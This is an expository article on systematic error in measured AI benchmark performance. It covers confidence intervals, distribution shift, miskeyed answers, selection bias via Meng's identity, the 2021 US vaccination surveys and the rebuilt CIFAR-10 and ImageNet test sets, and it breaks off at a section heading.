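# Systematic error in measured AI performance: distribution shift, wrong labels and selection bias

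## What a reported score estimates and what its confidence interval covers

Developers and researchers mostly measure an AI model's performance by testing it on a fixed set of cases, called items. An item may be an exam question, a programming task, an X-ray image or a patient's record, and a published set of items is a benchmark. Each item has a recorded answer, called its label or answer key. A grader (a program, a person or another AI model) marks the model's output right or wrong against that answer, and the score is the share of items marked right.

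Few people care about the particular items in a test. A hospital wants to know how often a diagnostic system will be right about its own patients, and a company choosing a language model wants to know how well it will handle customers' requests. The full set of cases that a score should represent is the target population, and the score estimates the model's accuracy on it. Some of the error in that estimate comes from chance in which items ended up in the test. The rest comes from items unlike the cases met in use, mistakes in the answer key, and ways of collecting items that favoured easy or hard ones. Each of these pushes the score in the same direction however long the test is. The confidence interval that sometimes accompanies a score accounts for very little besides the chance error.

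### From 880 correct answers to an interval

If a model answers 880 of 1,000 items correctly, its score is 88%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard method for calculating a confidence interval for such a score. Each correct answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, so the variance of a single item's mark is 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.1056. The average of 1,000 independent marks has a thousandth of that variance. The standard error is the square root of this smaller variance, √(0.1056 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0103, or about 1.03 percentage points. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent marks is approximately normally distributed, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The 95% interval is therefore 88% plus or minus 2.0 points, or about 86% to 90%.

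In most cases nobody drew the test items from a larger set, so to treat them as "draws", Miller supposes that they came at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. The 95% describes what would happen if somebody repeatedly drew a fresh 1,000 items from the same super-population, gave them to the same model, marked the answers in the same way and computed a new interval each time. About 95% of those intervals would contain the model's accuracy across the whole super-population. That long-run share is the coverage of the method.

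Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value over repeated studies. A particular interval, such as 86% to 90%, either contains the true value or does not (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). A 95% interval is also a poor forecast of the next test's score. If two independent, unbiased studies measure the same quantity with equal precision, the second estimate falls inside the first study's 95% interval only 83% of the time.

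Even when items are drawn ideally, the usual interval can miss its stated coverage if there are few of them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 items for models whose true accuracy they had set, and counted how often the interval contained that accuracy. At 100 items, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The usual formula also gives a model that scores 20 out of 20 a standard error of zero, and so an interval of zero width. Among other remedies, they recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every accuracy under which the observed count would be unsurprising. For 880 out of 1,000 it runs from 85.8% to 89.9%, so the choice of interval hardly matters in a test of this length.

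The right width for a confidence interval depends on which accuracy it estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 overview from the US standards agency, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on exactly these questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the broader universe of questions like them). The usual interval treats the questions as a sample from that universe, so it is valid for generalized accuracy. It is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and only the model's answers vary. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on using language models to screen abstracts for literature reviews, describes the limiting case of benchmark accuracy, in which sampling error has no meaning because the evaluator has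 the true and predicted classification of every abstract in a review, which is the complete population.

So the interval of 86% to 90% applies to questions similar to those in the benchmark. The calculation doesn't use any information about whether those questions resemble the ones users will ask.

### When the interval also describes performance in use

The interval also describes performance in use only if the items are a random draw from the target population, the grading is correct, and an item's chance of entering the test does not depend on whether the model succeeds on it. Invented numbers, all compatible with the same score of 880 out of 1,000, illustrate how easily each requirement can fail.

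A distribution shift is a difference between test cases and target cases. Suppose a third of users' requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the model gets 70% of those right and 88% of the others. Its accuracy in use is then 82%, four points below the bottom of the interval. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a realistic example. Contestants in the AIME, a mathematics competition, can't use calculators, so its problems have numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A score on a benchmark that reuses those problems would not predict performance on problems with larger numbers.

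Suppose the items are a fair sample, but the answer key is wrong on 40 of them, and the model answers all 40 correctly but is marked wrong. Its score is 88%, although it answered 920 items correctly, or 92%. Grading errors can also raise a score, for example when a lenient grader accepts wrong outputs.

The remaining requirement concerns how items are selected. Suppose the benchmark's developers wrote 1,500 questions and, to keep the test hard, removed 500 that an earlier model had solved. If the present model would have solved all 500 too, its accuracy on the questions as written is 1,380 out of 1,500, again 92%. This selection effect overlaps with distribution shift, since a filtered test is also unrepresentative, but it is harder to see. The filter removes questions based on whether a model solved them, so the remaining items can match the target population in topic, length and language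 and still give the wrong score.

In each of these cases the interval would still be 86% to 90%. Greenland and colleagues list random selection among the assumptions behind all common confidence intervals and call the intervals "only a best-case measure" of the uncertainty left by the data.

Two related problems, contamination and a lack of construct validity, are distinct from these. Contamination occurs when a model has trained on the test items, and the model may then score higher than it would on unseen ones. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore suggests keeping questions or answers private. A test lacks construct validity when it measures some ability other than the one it is supposed to measure, which can happen even if its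 scores are error-free.

### Sampling error and systematic error

Sampling error is the part of the difference between a score and the true value that comes from the chance draw of items. It shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so a test four times as long has half the standard error. Systematic error, or bias, is the part that remains however many items the evaluator draws in the same way. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *Reality Check* that metrology, the science of measurement, includes both kinds of error in its estimates of uncertainty. The interval in the example accounts only for sampling error.

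Bias does more damage to coverage as a test grows. Suppose that tests built in a certain way give the model 88% on average, while its accuracy in use is 86%, a bias of two points. The normal approximation then gives these figures for the usual 95% interval:

| Items in the test | Half-width of the interval | Share of intervals containing the true 86% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.0 points | 84% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 51% |
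| 4,000 | 1.0 point | 3% |
| 16,000 | 0.5 points | practically none |

The short test does better only because its interval happens to be wide enough to include the true value. Epidemiologists see the same problem in large cohort studies. *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, a 2007 paper on pesticide research, recommends quantifying bias especially when conventional intervals are narrow, because such studies look like a sound basis for policy even when only their random error has been quantified.

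Better statistics can improve the interval without reducing the bias. One common mistake is to treat related items as independent. Reading tests often include many questions about a single passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss several of them. Clustered standard errors account for this by including the correlations within each group. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the naive estimate of 0.44. If the 1,000 items in the example were ten questions on each of 100 passages, and the model always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the test would contain only 100 independent observations, and the interval would widen to about 82% to 94%. The wider interval better reflects chance variation, but a wrong answer key would shift the centre of both intervals by the same amount.

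The other usual refinement is to run the evaluation several times. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a score varies with the answers sampled as well as with the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces only the variation from sampling answers. In Miller's worked example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and six cut it by five ninths, and no number of reruns can remove more than two thirds. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both sources of variation over more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, varying answers typically add more noise than the choice of questions, so reruns are often well worth doing. However, they do not correct errors in the answer key.

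The same goes for the wording of the items. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, observe that averaging marks into a score treats each mark as the truth plus an error that averages out to zero. That assumption is tolerable for human test-takers, but a language model's performance shifts systematically with phrasing, settings and surrounding context. There is little reason to expect these shifts to cancel, because a benchmark normally has one phrasing per question, all from the same few people or the same pipeline. Running the same prompts again reproduces the shifts.

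### Level and ranking

A model's level is its score, and its ranking is its place among other models. A bias can distort one without affecting the other. Suppose a second model is marked right on 855 of the same 1,000 items, 2.5 percentage points behind the first. If each model lost 40 marks because of the 40 faulty keys, both levels are four points too low but the gap is correct. But if the second model makes the same mistakes as the key, perhaps because both drew on the same erroneous source, it has gained 40 marks that it should not have. The true counts are then 920 and 815, and the true gap is 10.5 points instead of 2.5. Whether a ranking is correct therefore depends on whether the bias affects the models equally, which cannot be determined from a table of scores.

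Shared items also reduce the sampling error of the difference. If the evaluator treats the two scores as independent, the 2.5-point gap has a confidence interval of about plus or minus 3.0 points and could be due to chance. But models tend to do badly on the same questions, so Miller recommends taking the difference item by item, which removes the variation they share. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' item scores, the margin falls to 2.1 points and the lead is statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), a paper presenting software for such comparisons, reanalysed one public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

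Some evidence suggests that models' rankings are more robust than their scores. Jo and Wilson scored seven open-source models on eight tasks, using both plain averages and item response theory, which accounts for the difficulty of each question. The two methods generally ranked the models in the same order. However, both used the same marks, so the comparison does not test whether rankings hold up when the marks are wrong.

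### How often papers report any uncertainty

Most benchmark papers report no confidence interval. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, narrowed them down by keyword and a first screening with a language model, and had 29 experts read the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 16.0% of these used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Its coding also involved judgement, and where two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even if the 16.0% is off by a few points, most of the papers used neither method. Readers cannot tell which of the differences reported in those papers are noise, though the survey *EvalSafetyGap*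 (2026) cautions that the figure does not mean they all are.

AI companies now print error bars more often, but many of these show a narrower interval than readers may assume. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at recent charts from several developers and found that the bars mostly showed one standard error either way, often with no label. In the running example, such a bar would run from 87% to 89%, a range with about 68% coverage under ideal conditions.

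The review by Bean and colleagues also reports where benchmark items came from, which bears more directly on bias. It found that 12.3% of the benchmarks relied entirely on data that happened to be at hand, and a further 27.0% did so in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, including 7.0% that used nothing else. Many of the others chose items by rule or by judgement. This can give a test good breadth, but a standard error computed for such a test assumes that the items were drawn at random, which they were not.

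## How shift, wrong labels and selection bias a score

How often a confidence interval misses the true value depends on the ratio of the bias to the standard error. *Bias-aware meta-analysis* (2026), a paper on pooling the results of several studies, gives the relevant distribution. If an estimate varies normally around the true value plus a fixed bias, its error, measured in standard errors, follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean equal to this ratio instead of zero. A 95% interval contains the true value when this error lies between −1.96 and 1.96.

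A bias of one standard error moves the centre of the estimates to 1, so the upper limit is only 0.96 standard errors above it. Coverage drops from 95% to 83%, and nearly all the estimates outside the limits fall on the same side. A bias of half a standard error does little harm, since coverage is still 92%, but coverage falls to 48% at two standard errors and 15% at three.

When the bias is fixed, a longer test has worse coverage because the standard error shrinks while the bias stays the same. On a score of 88%, a one-point bias equals about one standard error at 1,000 items, two at 4,000 and three at 9,000. *Prediction of Rare Channel Conditions using Bayesian Statistics and Extreme Value Theory* (2024), a paper on communication channels, reports that any bias takes the coverage of a two-sided interval to zero as observations accumulate. In a large enough test, a lower bound, such as a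 claim that accuracy is at least 86%, is almost always false if the bias inflates the score and almost always true if the bias lowers it.

A longer test can be slightly more accurate even though its confidence interval almost never contains the true score. The usual measure of total error is the root mean squared error, the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the squared standard error. For a score near 88% with a bias of two points, it falls only from 2.25 points at 1,000 items to 2.02 at 16,000. Some biases shrink with more data. *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* contrasts a method whose bias is constant with one whose bias is inversely proportional to the number of observations. The shrinking bias soon becomes negligible relative to the standard error, which falls only with the square root of that number. Biases in test scores are mostly constant, because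 items collected in the same way have the same mix of requests, the same rate of wrong answer keys and the same selection filter.

### Distribution shift

Each case in a test has an input, such as a patient's scan, and a correct outcome, such as whether the patient has a tumour. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the probability of each outcome for a given input stays the same. This can happen when a clinic's patients are older than those in the test, provided that patients of the same age with the same scan have the same risk in both places. Under label shift, some outcomes become more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, tumours may be rarer in the clinic but look no different on a scan. Under concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. For example, the same question about a tax allowance can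 have a different correct answer after the law changes.

Label shift can make a system's positive results much less reliable while barely changing its accuracy. Suppose a system detects a disease in 90% of the patients who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of those who don't (its specificity). If half the patients in the test have the disease, accuracy is 85%. In a clinic where 5% have it, accuracy is 80.5%. But a positive result was right 82% of the time in the test and is right only 19% of the time in the clinic, because patients without the disease, who produce the false alarms, now far outnumber those with it.

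Most discussions of distribution shift in language models concern changes in the mix of requests. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of easy requests correctly and 60% of hard ones. A test with 80% easy and 20% hard requests gives a score of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. If users send equal numbers of each, accuracy in use is 77.5%, even though the assistant does as well on each kind of request as it did in the test. If it also answers only 50% of users' hard requests correctly, compared with 60% in the test, accuracy is 72.5%.

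| | 60% of hard requests right | 50% of hard requests right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard (the test) | 88% | 86% |
| 50% easy, 50% hard (in use) | 77.5% | 72.5% |

The score fell by 15.5 points in total. The new mix of requests alone would lower it by 10.5 points, and the worse answers alone would lower it by 2. The other 3 points come from the combination, because accuracy fell on the same requests that became more common. An analyst who changes the mix first will therefore attribute 10.5 points to the mix and 5 to worse answers, while one who changes the answers first will attribute 13.5 to the mix and 2 to worse answers. Both splits are valid, so anyone who divides a drop between causes needs to state the order they used.

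Separating the causes matters because reweighting the test data can correct only one of them, the shift. An evaluator who estimates the mix in use from data on real requests can give the hard items half the total weight, which changes the score to 77.5%. This widens the margin of error from 2.0 points to about 3.5, because only 200 items in a test of 1,000 are hard and they now account for half the result. The interval, 74% to 81%, still misses the true 72.5%, because the assistant does worse on the hard requests outside the test and reweighting cannot correct for that. Reweighting also cannot account for any kind of request that the test lacks altogether.

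Whether the fall from 60% to 50% on hard requests counts as a change in the mix depends on how finely the evaluator categorizes them. Suppose half the hard requests in the test were moderately hard, with 80% right, and half were very hard, with 40% right. If very hard requests make up three quarters of the hard ones in use, accuracy on hard requests falls to 50% even though the assistant does no worse in either category. An evaluator who recorded these finer categories would call this covariate shift and could correct for it. If the evaluator recorded only "easy" and "hard", the fall would look like a change in how the assistant performs on the same inputs.

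A change in the mix of easy and hard requests can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second assistant gets 92% of easy requests right and 70% of hard ones. It scores 87.6% on the test, just below the first assistant's 88%, but in use it gets 81% right while the first gets 77.5%.

When evaluators enlarge a test with cases from elsewhere, the bias can grow along with the number of items. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) examines the corresponding problem for training data, using records from intensive care units in US hospitals. A hospital that has used up its own records can add those of other hospitals, but the combined data may resemble its patients less than its own records did, and the resulting model may be less accurate for them. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, each added source makes the combined data less like the target population. Mixing sources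 affects test scores too. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a hospital's own 500 test cases and on 90% of 4,500 cases from other places. The pooled score is 89%, which is nine points too high for that hospital, even though the margin of error has fallen from 3.5 points to 0.9.

### Wrong answer keys

A short formula gives the effect of wrong keys on a score. Let e be the share of items with a wrong key. On the other items, a share of 1 − e, the model earns a mark whenever it answers correctly. Call its accuracy there A. On the miskeyed items it earns a mark only if its output matches the wrong key, which happens at some rate m. Adding the two gives

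measured score = A(1 − e) + e × m.

If 6% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, a weaker model can outscore a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model gets 95% of the correctly keyed items right and matches 2% of the wrong keys. It scores 0.95 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.02, or 89.4%. A weaker model that gets 93% of the correctly keyed items right but matches half of the wrong keys scores 0.93 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.50, or 90.4%, one point higher. If each question has only one right answer, every match with a wrong key is a mistake, so the weaker model's true accuracy over all items is at most 90.4%. The stronger model's true accuracy is 95% if it does as well on the miskeyed items as on the rest, which puts it at least 4.6 points ahead.

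A model that made no mistakes would score 94% on this benchmark, because it would match none of the wrong keys. To score higher, a model has to reproduce some of the errors. A score of 97%, for example, requires matching at least half of the wrong keys, so it should worry the developer more than a score of 93%.

Wrong keys that occur at random only lower the maximum score and compress the scores. Suppose each question has four options and a miskeyed item is equally likely to have any of the three wrong ones as its key. A model that gets 5% of the miskeyed items wrong then matches the key on about 1.7% of them, because a third of its mistakes coincide with the key. If every model is as accurate on the miskeyed items as on the others, substituting this into the formula gives a measured score of 0.92 × A + 0.02. This linear relationship is the same for all models, so their order is unchanged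 and each gap between them shrinks by 8%. The smaller gaps are somewhat harder to tell from chance, but a longer test can make up for that.

Wrong keys can reverse the order of two models only if the rates at which the models match those keys differ by more than the gap in A multiplied by (1 − e)/e. At 6% wrong keys the multiplier is 15.7, so reversing a two-point gap takes a difference of more than 31 points in the matching rates. The two models above differ by 48 points. At 1% wrong keys the multiplier is 99, and no difference in matching rates could reverse a two-point gap. Sampling error aside, wrong keys alone cannot account for a measured lead larger than e. Leads among the best models on leaderboards are often a point or less, so even a low rate of wrong keys leaves their order uncertain.

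Matching rates can differ greatly only if the model's mistakes and the key's have a common source. The people who wrote the key may have held a popular misconception that the model picked up from its training text. Another model may have produced the key, which gives closely related models an advantage. Or the benchmark may have leaked into the training data, wrong answers included, and the model has memorised them. Each of these produces errors in a consistent direction. An evaluator can't distinguish them from harmless slips using the rate e alone, and has to look at what the models answered on the miskeyed items.

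Grader errors work in much the same way. If a grader passes some wrong outputs and fails some right ones, the measured score differs from true accuracy. Evaluators can correct for this if they know both error rates.

### Selection and Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact expression for the error that selection causes. Suppose users send N requests and evaluators grade n of them. For each request, let G be 1 if the model handles it correctly and 0 if not, and let R be 1 if evaluators grade it and 0 if not. The reported score is the sum of R × G divided by the sum of R. Dividing both sums by N shows that the score equals the average of R × G over all requests divided by the average of R. The average of R is the sampling fraction, f = n/N.

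The true accuracy is the average of G. Subtracting it from the score leaves the average of R × G minus the product of the averages of R and G, all divided by f. The numerator is the covariance of R and G, and a covariance equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. Since R takes only the values 0 and 1, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that by f gives √((1 − f)/f), which is the same as √((N − n)/n). So, with σ for the standard deviation of G,

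error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

Meng describes the three factors as data quality, data quantity and problem difficulty. The expression only rewrites the difference between two averages, so it holds however the sample was selected, provided the recorded values of G are correct.

Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, evaluators grade 10,000, and the correlation between being graded and being handled correctly is 0.01. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.4. The error is 0.01 × √99 × 0.4, or 4 points, so the reported score is 84%. The usual 95% interval has a half-width of 0.8 points. The bias is ten standard errors, so the interval will almost certainly exclude the true 80%.

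A correlation of 0.01 between success and being graded is enough to raise the measured success rate from 80% to 84%. To arrive at 84%, the evaluators must have graded about 8,400 of the 800,000 successes and 1,600 of the 200,000 failures, or 1.05% and 0.80%. A success was therefore about 30% more likely than a failure to be graded. That could easily happen if, for example, users whose request failed tended to leave before rating the answer. The correlation is small mainly because so few requests are graded. Even if the evaluators graded only successes, it would reach just 0.05. Under random sampling it would typically be about 1/√N, or 0.001 for these million requests, which is why random samples are accurate.

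Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample with the same mean squared error. For a large population it is approximately

effective sample size = n / ((N − n) × ρ²),

which in the example comes to about 100. The 10,000 graded requests are worth about 100 chosen at random. This number contains no information beyond the error itself, since it also equals (σ/error)², here (0.4/0.04)². Its use is in showing how much work the grading of the other 9,900 requests wasted, at least for estimating overall accuracy.

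*Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, explains that a sample of 99% of a population has almost no error even if its selection is somewhat biased, but that this protection is weak for samples that are merely big. The intuition that a very large sample must be nearly right comes from samples that are nearly complete. By Meng's calculation, if the correlation between being in the sample and the value being measured is 0.05, data on half the population are worth no more than a random sample of 400, even when that half is about 115 million people, as it was for US voters in 2016.

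Meng estimated the correlation using the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large survey conducted around the 2016 US election. For reporting an intention to vote for Donald Trump, it was about −0.005, meaning that Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to appear in the data as supporters. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as answers from a random sample of about 400. As expected, the more voters a state had, the further Trump's actual share lay outside the usual interval, on average.

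Meng calls this pattern the law of large populations. With a fixed correlation, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of N. A larger population does not by itself make the score less accurate. If the company's traffic grows a hundredfold and evaluators still grade 1% of it with the same preference for successes, the score is still 84%. The bias rises from 10 standard errors to 100 only because the larger sample has a smaller standard error. If they keep grading 10,000 requests instead, the error again stays at four points and the correlation falls. Evaluators cannot calculate the correlation from the graded requests alone, since R equals 1 for all of them. They need an outside figure for the whole population.

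### The 2021 vaccination surveys

The identity is algebra, so data can't refute it, but data can show whether the correlations in real samples are large enough to matter. COVID-19 vaccination in the United States offered an unusually good opportunity to check this, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was counting first doses while several surveys were asking people whether they had had one. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count.

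The largest survey, which Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group ran with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May 2021 it overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 responses per wave, was 14 points too high. The Axios-Ipsos panel had only about 1,000 respondents per wave. Its error was 4.2 points by then, but over the whole period its 95% intervals contained the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Delphi-Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and had essentially no chance of containing the CDC's figure.

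Bradley and colleagues estimated that a week of Delphi-Facebook responses in April had an effective sample size below 10. The short form of the formula gives a similar result, since an error of 17 points with a standard deviation near 0.5 corresponds to a random sample of eight or nine people. The official count may be off because states report some doses late, so Bradley and colleagues repeated the analysis with the CDC's figures 5% and 10% higher and lower. Errors of that size could not explain a gap of 17 points.

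Part of the overestimate came from who answered the survey. Delphi-Facebook adjusted its results for age and gender but not for education or race. Even after the adjustment, the share of people without a college degree, who had lower vaccination rates, was nearly 20 points too low. The missing adjustments can't explain the whole overestimate, because Household Pulse did adjust for education and race and was still more than ten points too high in late May. Recruitment seems to have mattered more. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the panel using only the variables that Delphi-Facebook used, the panel overestimated vaccination by 2 points, while Delphi-Facebook overestimated it by 11 points at the time.

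The panel did well because of how Ipsos chose its members. Its small size only made its intervals wide enough to cover a moderate error. Two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined also missed the official figure, so the comparison does not show that small surveys are accurate.

### The reply from the survey's designers

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who had helped to design and run the Delphi-Facebook survey, defended it in *Big data, big problems*. They were replying to an earlier version of the paper, which put the survey's effective sample size at 20. They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy. They objected to using the correlation as an index of data quality, and to judging the survey by a national vaccination level that it was never meant to estimate.

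Reinhart and Tibshirani argued that the correlation depends on how widely the outcome varies as well as on who responds. Their model has two equally large groups, one of which is always half as likely as the other to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 20% of the more vaccinated group have had the vaccine, the true overall rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. When 80% of that group have had it, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error has quadrupled and the correlation has nearly tripled, although nobody has become more or less willing to respond. A rising correlation is therefore weak evidence that a sample is getting worse. Bradley and colleagues had made the same point, but Reinhart and Tibshirani thought it undermined the index more than their paper acknowledged.

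In practice, an analyst calculates the correlation by taking the total error and solving the identity for ρ, so the result includes any measurement error in the answers. Reinhart and Tibshirani give two extreme examples, both for a population in which half the people are vaccinated. In the first, an intimidating interviewer questions a perfect random sample, and everyone claims to be vaccinated. The calculated correlation is large, even though there is no selection. In the second, only vaccinated people respond, but half of them misread the question and say they are unvaccinated. The survey gives the correct 50% and the calculated correlation is near zero, despite the extreme selection. Similarly, when a test is scored, a lenient grader's errors on a random sample of requests would look like a selection effect, and a harsh grader's errors could hide a real one.

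Such errors may have affected the three surveys. Delphi-Facebook and Household Pulse asked people directly whether they had been vaccinated. Axios-Ipsos asked whether they knew anyone who had been, and one of the possible answers was "Yes, I have received the vaccine." That wording may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. Reinhart and Tibshirani offer this only as a possibility, since nobody had asked the same people both versions of the question.

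Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation includes measurement error and say this makes it a more general index of data quality. They argue that the effective sample size is still valid because it depends only on the total error. This seems right at the national level, since a 17-point error is equally large whatever its cause. But the effective sample size does not show how much of the error came from selection, so survey designers cannot use it to decide whether to change their recruitment or their questions.

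The survey's designers also objected that it existed to spot trends and compare places. To test this, Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples of various sizes to find how many people it would take to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. It took nearly 4,000 on 27 March 2021, one of the survey's worst dates, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer. A random sample of 20 could not include every state. The survey was therefore far better at ranking states than at measuring the level of vaccination, though still much less informative than 250,000 random responses would have been.

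In *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2023), who had no part in the earlier exchange, found support for both sides. In India, a week of responses to the same Facebook survey had a median effective sample size of 2 for the level of vaccination. A telephone survey of about 2,700 people had an effective sample size of only 9, with errors of 5 to 20 points, even though its design was random. In the United States, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was about 15 for the level but about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next, because most of the bias was the same in both weeks and cancelled out. Bradley and colleagues had nevertheless found that the survey exaggerated the pace of vaccination over several months. Both findings can be true. The median error in the weekly change was only 0.7 points, but repeated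 in the same direction every week, it would add up to nearly ten points over the fourteen weeks that Yang and colleagues studied.

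## Benchmarks rebuilt from scratch and rescored

Nobody knows a model's true accuracy on the target population, so researchers can't check a benchmark against it the way they could check the vaccination surveys against an official count. The nearest substitute is to rebuild the benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they can, with the same source of items, labeling instructions and filters, and then score the same models on both versions. If the versions differed only by chance, each model's two scores would agree to within their confidence intervals. A larger gap means that at least one version has a systematic error. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both versions share any bias in the procedure itself, such as a source of photographs unlike those the system will be used on.

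### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost ten years, often adjusting their models until the test score went up.

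For CIFAR-10, the team drew new images from the larger collection that had supplied the originals, and two of its graduate students took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, the team took photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace used for the original. The new sets had 2,000 and 10,000 images respectively, enough for 95% confidence intervals of about one percentage point either way.

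The team split the gap between the two scores into three terms. Let S be the original test set and D the full population of images that the original recipe could have produced. Let S′ and D′ be the same for the new recipe, and let A be a model's accuracy on each. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, or how much years of tuning on the images in S have inflated the score. The extreme case of such tuning is training on the test items themselves. The second is the distribution gap, the shift between the distributions the two recipes produce. The last is sampling error in the new test set, because no model had been tuned on it.

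Every model did worse on the new images. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Original test (95% interval) | New test (95% interval) | Rank before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% (98.1–98.6) | 95.5% (94.5–96.4) | 1, 1 |
| CIFAR-10, older method (random features) | 85.6% (84.9–86.3) | 73.1% (71.1–75.1) | 31, 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% (82.5–83.2) | 72.2% (71.3–73.1) | 1, 3 |
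| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% (56.1–57.0) | 44.0% (43.0–45.0) | 64, 64 |

Sampling error can't explain the change in scores, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most two percentage points either way. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and the ImageNet model that fell from first to third tied with the new leader when scores are rounded to one decimal place.

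### Why the team ruled out overfitting

Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the distribution gap rather than the adaptivity gap, because the newest and best models lost the least accuracy. Those models followed more rounds of tuning to the same test set, so they should have lost the most if tuning had inflated the scores. Each extra point on the original test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 had probably seen more tuning, because running models on it takes little compute, yet its models showed no more sign of overfitting than ImageNet's. Recht and colleagues conceded that they could not exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same amount.

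A harder test produces a slope above 1 by itself, so the slope is poor evidence that newer classifiers are more robust. In a simple model the team offers as an illustration, each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them through the cumulative normal curve. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every classifier moves down the curve by the same distance, which lowers scores near 100% by a few points and scores in the middle by many. A shift of 0.45 standard deviations takes a score of 98.4% to 95.5% and a score of 85.6% to 73.1%. These are the drops in the table for the best and the oldest CIFAR-10 methods. The case against overfitting still holds, because an adaptivity gap that grew with each generation would have pushed the best classifiers below the scores that a uniform increase in difficulty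 predicts.

Each Mechanical Turk worker saw a grid of photographs and picked out those showing a given class. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise what is in it. To find out what had made the new images harder, Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of candidates. All the images were correctly labelled, and only the rule for choosing among them differed.

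| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change from the original score |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest available | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule moved scores by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the worst and best post-AlexNet convolutional networks in the study. The headline results came from the first version because it seemed the most faithful. The original images averaged 0.71 in the same measurements, so the copy looked, if anything, slightly easier, which made a drop of nearly 12 points hard to understand.

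### The selection bias in the copy

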